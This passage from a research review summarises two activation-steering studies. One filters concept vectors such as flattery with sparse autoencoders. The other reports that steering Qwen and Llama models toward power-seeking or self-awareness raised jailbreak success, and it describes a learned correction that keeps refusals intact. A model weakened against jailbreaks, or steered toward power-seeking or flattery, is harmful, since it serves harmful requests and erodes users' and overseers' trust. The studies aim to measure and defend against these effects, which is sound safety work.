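Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, change the vector instead. They select the SAE entries whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, relative to how much the entries vary within each group. They multiply these entries by a factor g between 10 and 100, leave the others unchanged, convert the result back to an activation, and add the original reconstruction error. Finally, they compute a mean difference or train a classifier on the new activations. For the mean difference d, this amounts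 to

d′ = d + (g − 1) Σ cⱼwⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected entries, cⱼ is the difference between entry j's two averages, and wⱼ is its direction. The method therefore removes nothing from d. It makes the selected part so large that the rest matters less.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including flattery and political speech. They measured how much steering increased the share of answers that showed the desired behavior. Filtering raised this increase by 2 to 16 percentage points for the mean difference and by 4 to 14 points for the classifier. Political speech gained the most, rising from 20 to 36 percent with the mean difference.

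Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a gain of 2 points comes from a single prompt. The researchers tried 35 combinations of the number of entries and the factor g, along with many steering strengths. If they chose the best settings on the test prompts, some of the gain is luck. The method also needs a trained SAE for the model, and the search takes a lot of computation.

There is little evidence on side effects. A judge rated answers that showed the desired behavior for their relevance to the topic. The average rating was about the same with and without filtering, although it fell from 6.05 to 5.44 out of 10 for political speech with the mean difference. These ratings don't measure whether the filtered vector changed other behaviors less, and a higher success rate could come from a stronger push on everything related to the selected entries.

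### Protecting one behavior

If a researcher knows which behavior must not change, training can protect it directly. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, protect the refusal of harmful requests this way. They steered three models toward power-seeking, self-awareness and accepting human correction, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three behaviors and seven types of attack.

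| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Steering made all three models less safe. Removing the part of the steering vector along a known refusal direction helped only modestly, which fits Ong and colleagues' finding that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction doesn't predict how steering with it affects refusals.

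Li and Kasneci therefore learn which direction r to remove from the vector v:

v* = v − (r · v)r

Training optimizes r so that the model is at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it is without steering, under two constraints. The first limits the KL divergence between the model's outputs with v* and with v on prompts about the intended behavior, so that steering still works. The second keeps the model from becoming more likely to refuse harmless requests. Training increases a constraint's weight whenever r violates it and reduces the weight when r satisfies it.

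The corrected vectors kept 105 percent of the original steering effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 88 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and 113 percent in Llama. The protection also extended to three types of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. Across all the models, attacks and strengths they tested, steering with the corrected vectors never raised average attack success by more than 4.6 percentage points.

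The corrected vectors caused almost no extra refusals on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, they raised the refusal rate by up to 4.2 percentage points compared with the original vectors. In the case with the largest increase, the original vector had lowered the refusal rate, and the correction returned it to about its level without steering.

Training needs both the limit on false refusals and the constraint on the steering effect. In a test on Llama with the vector for accepting correction, leaving out the limit raised false refusals 13 points above the unsteered model's rate. Leaving out the constraint on the steering effect made the model accept correction less than it did without steering. Leaving out both raised false refusals by 50 points. The harmful part of a vector can therefore be separated only to a limited extent, since removing it without these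 constraints also damages the intended effect. Removing more directions didn't help much. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a second direction lowered attack success by another 1.9 points but cut the steering effect by more than half.

The method needs example prompts for every behavior it protects, and the researcher has to know in advance which behaviors are at risk. Li and Kasneci's constraints cover refusals and the intended behavior, so the corrected vectors could still cause many of the other side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.
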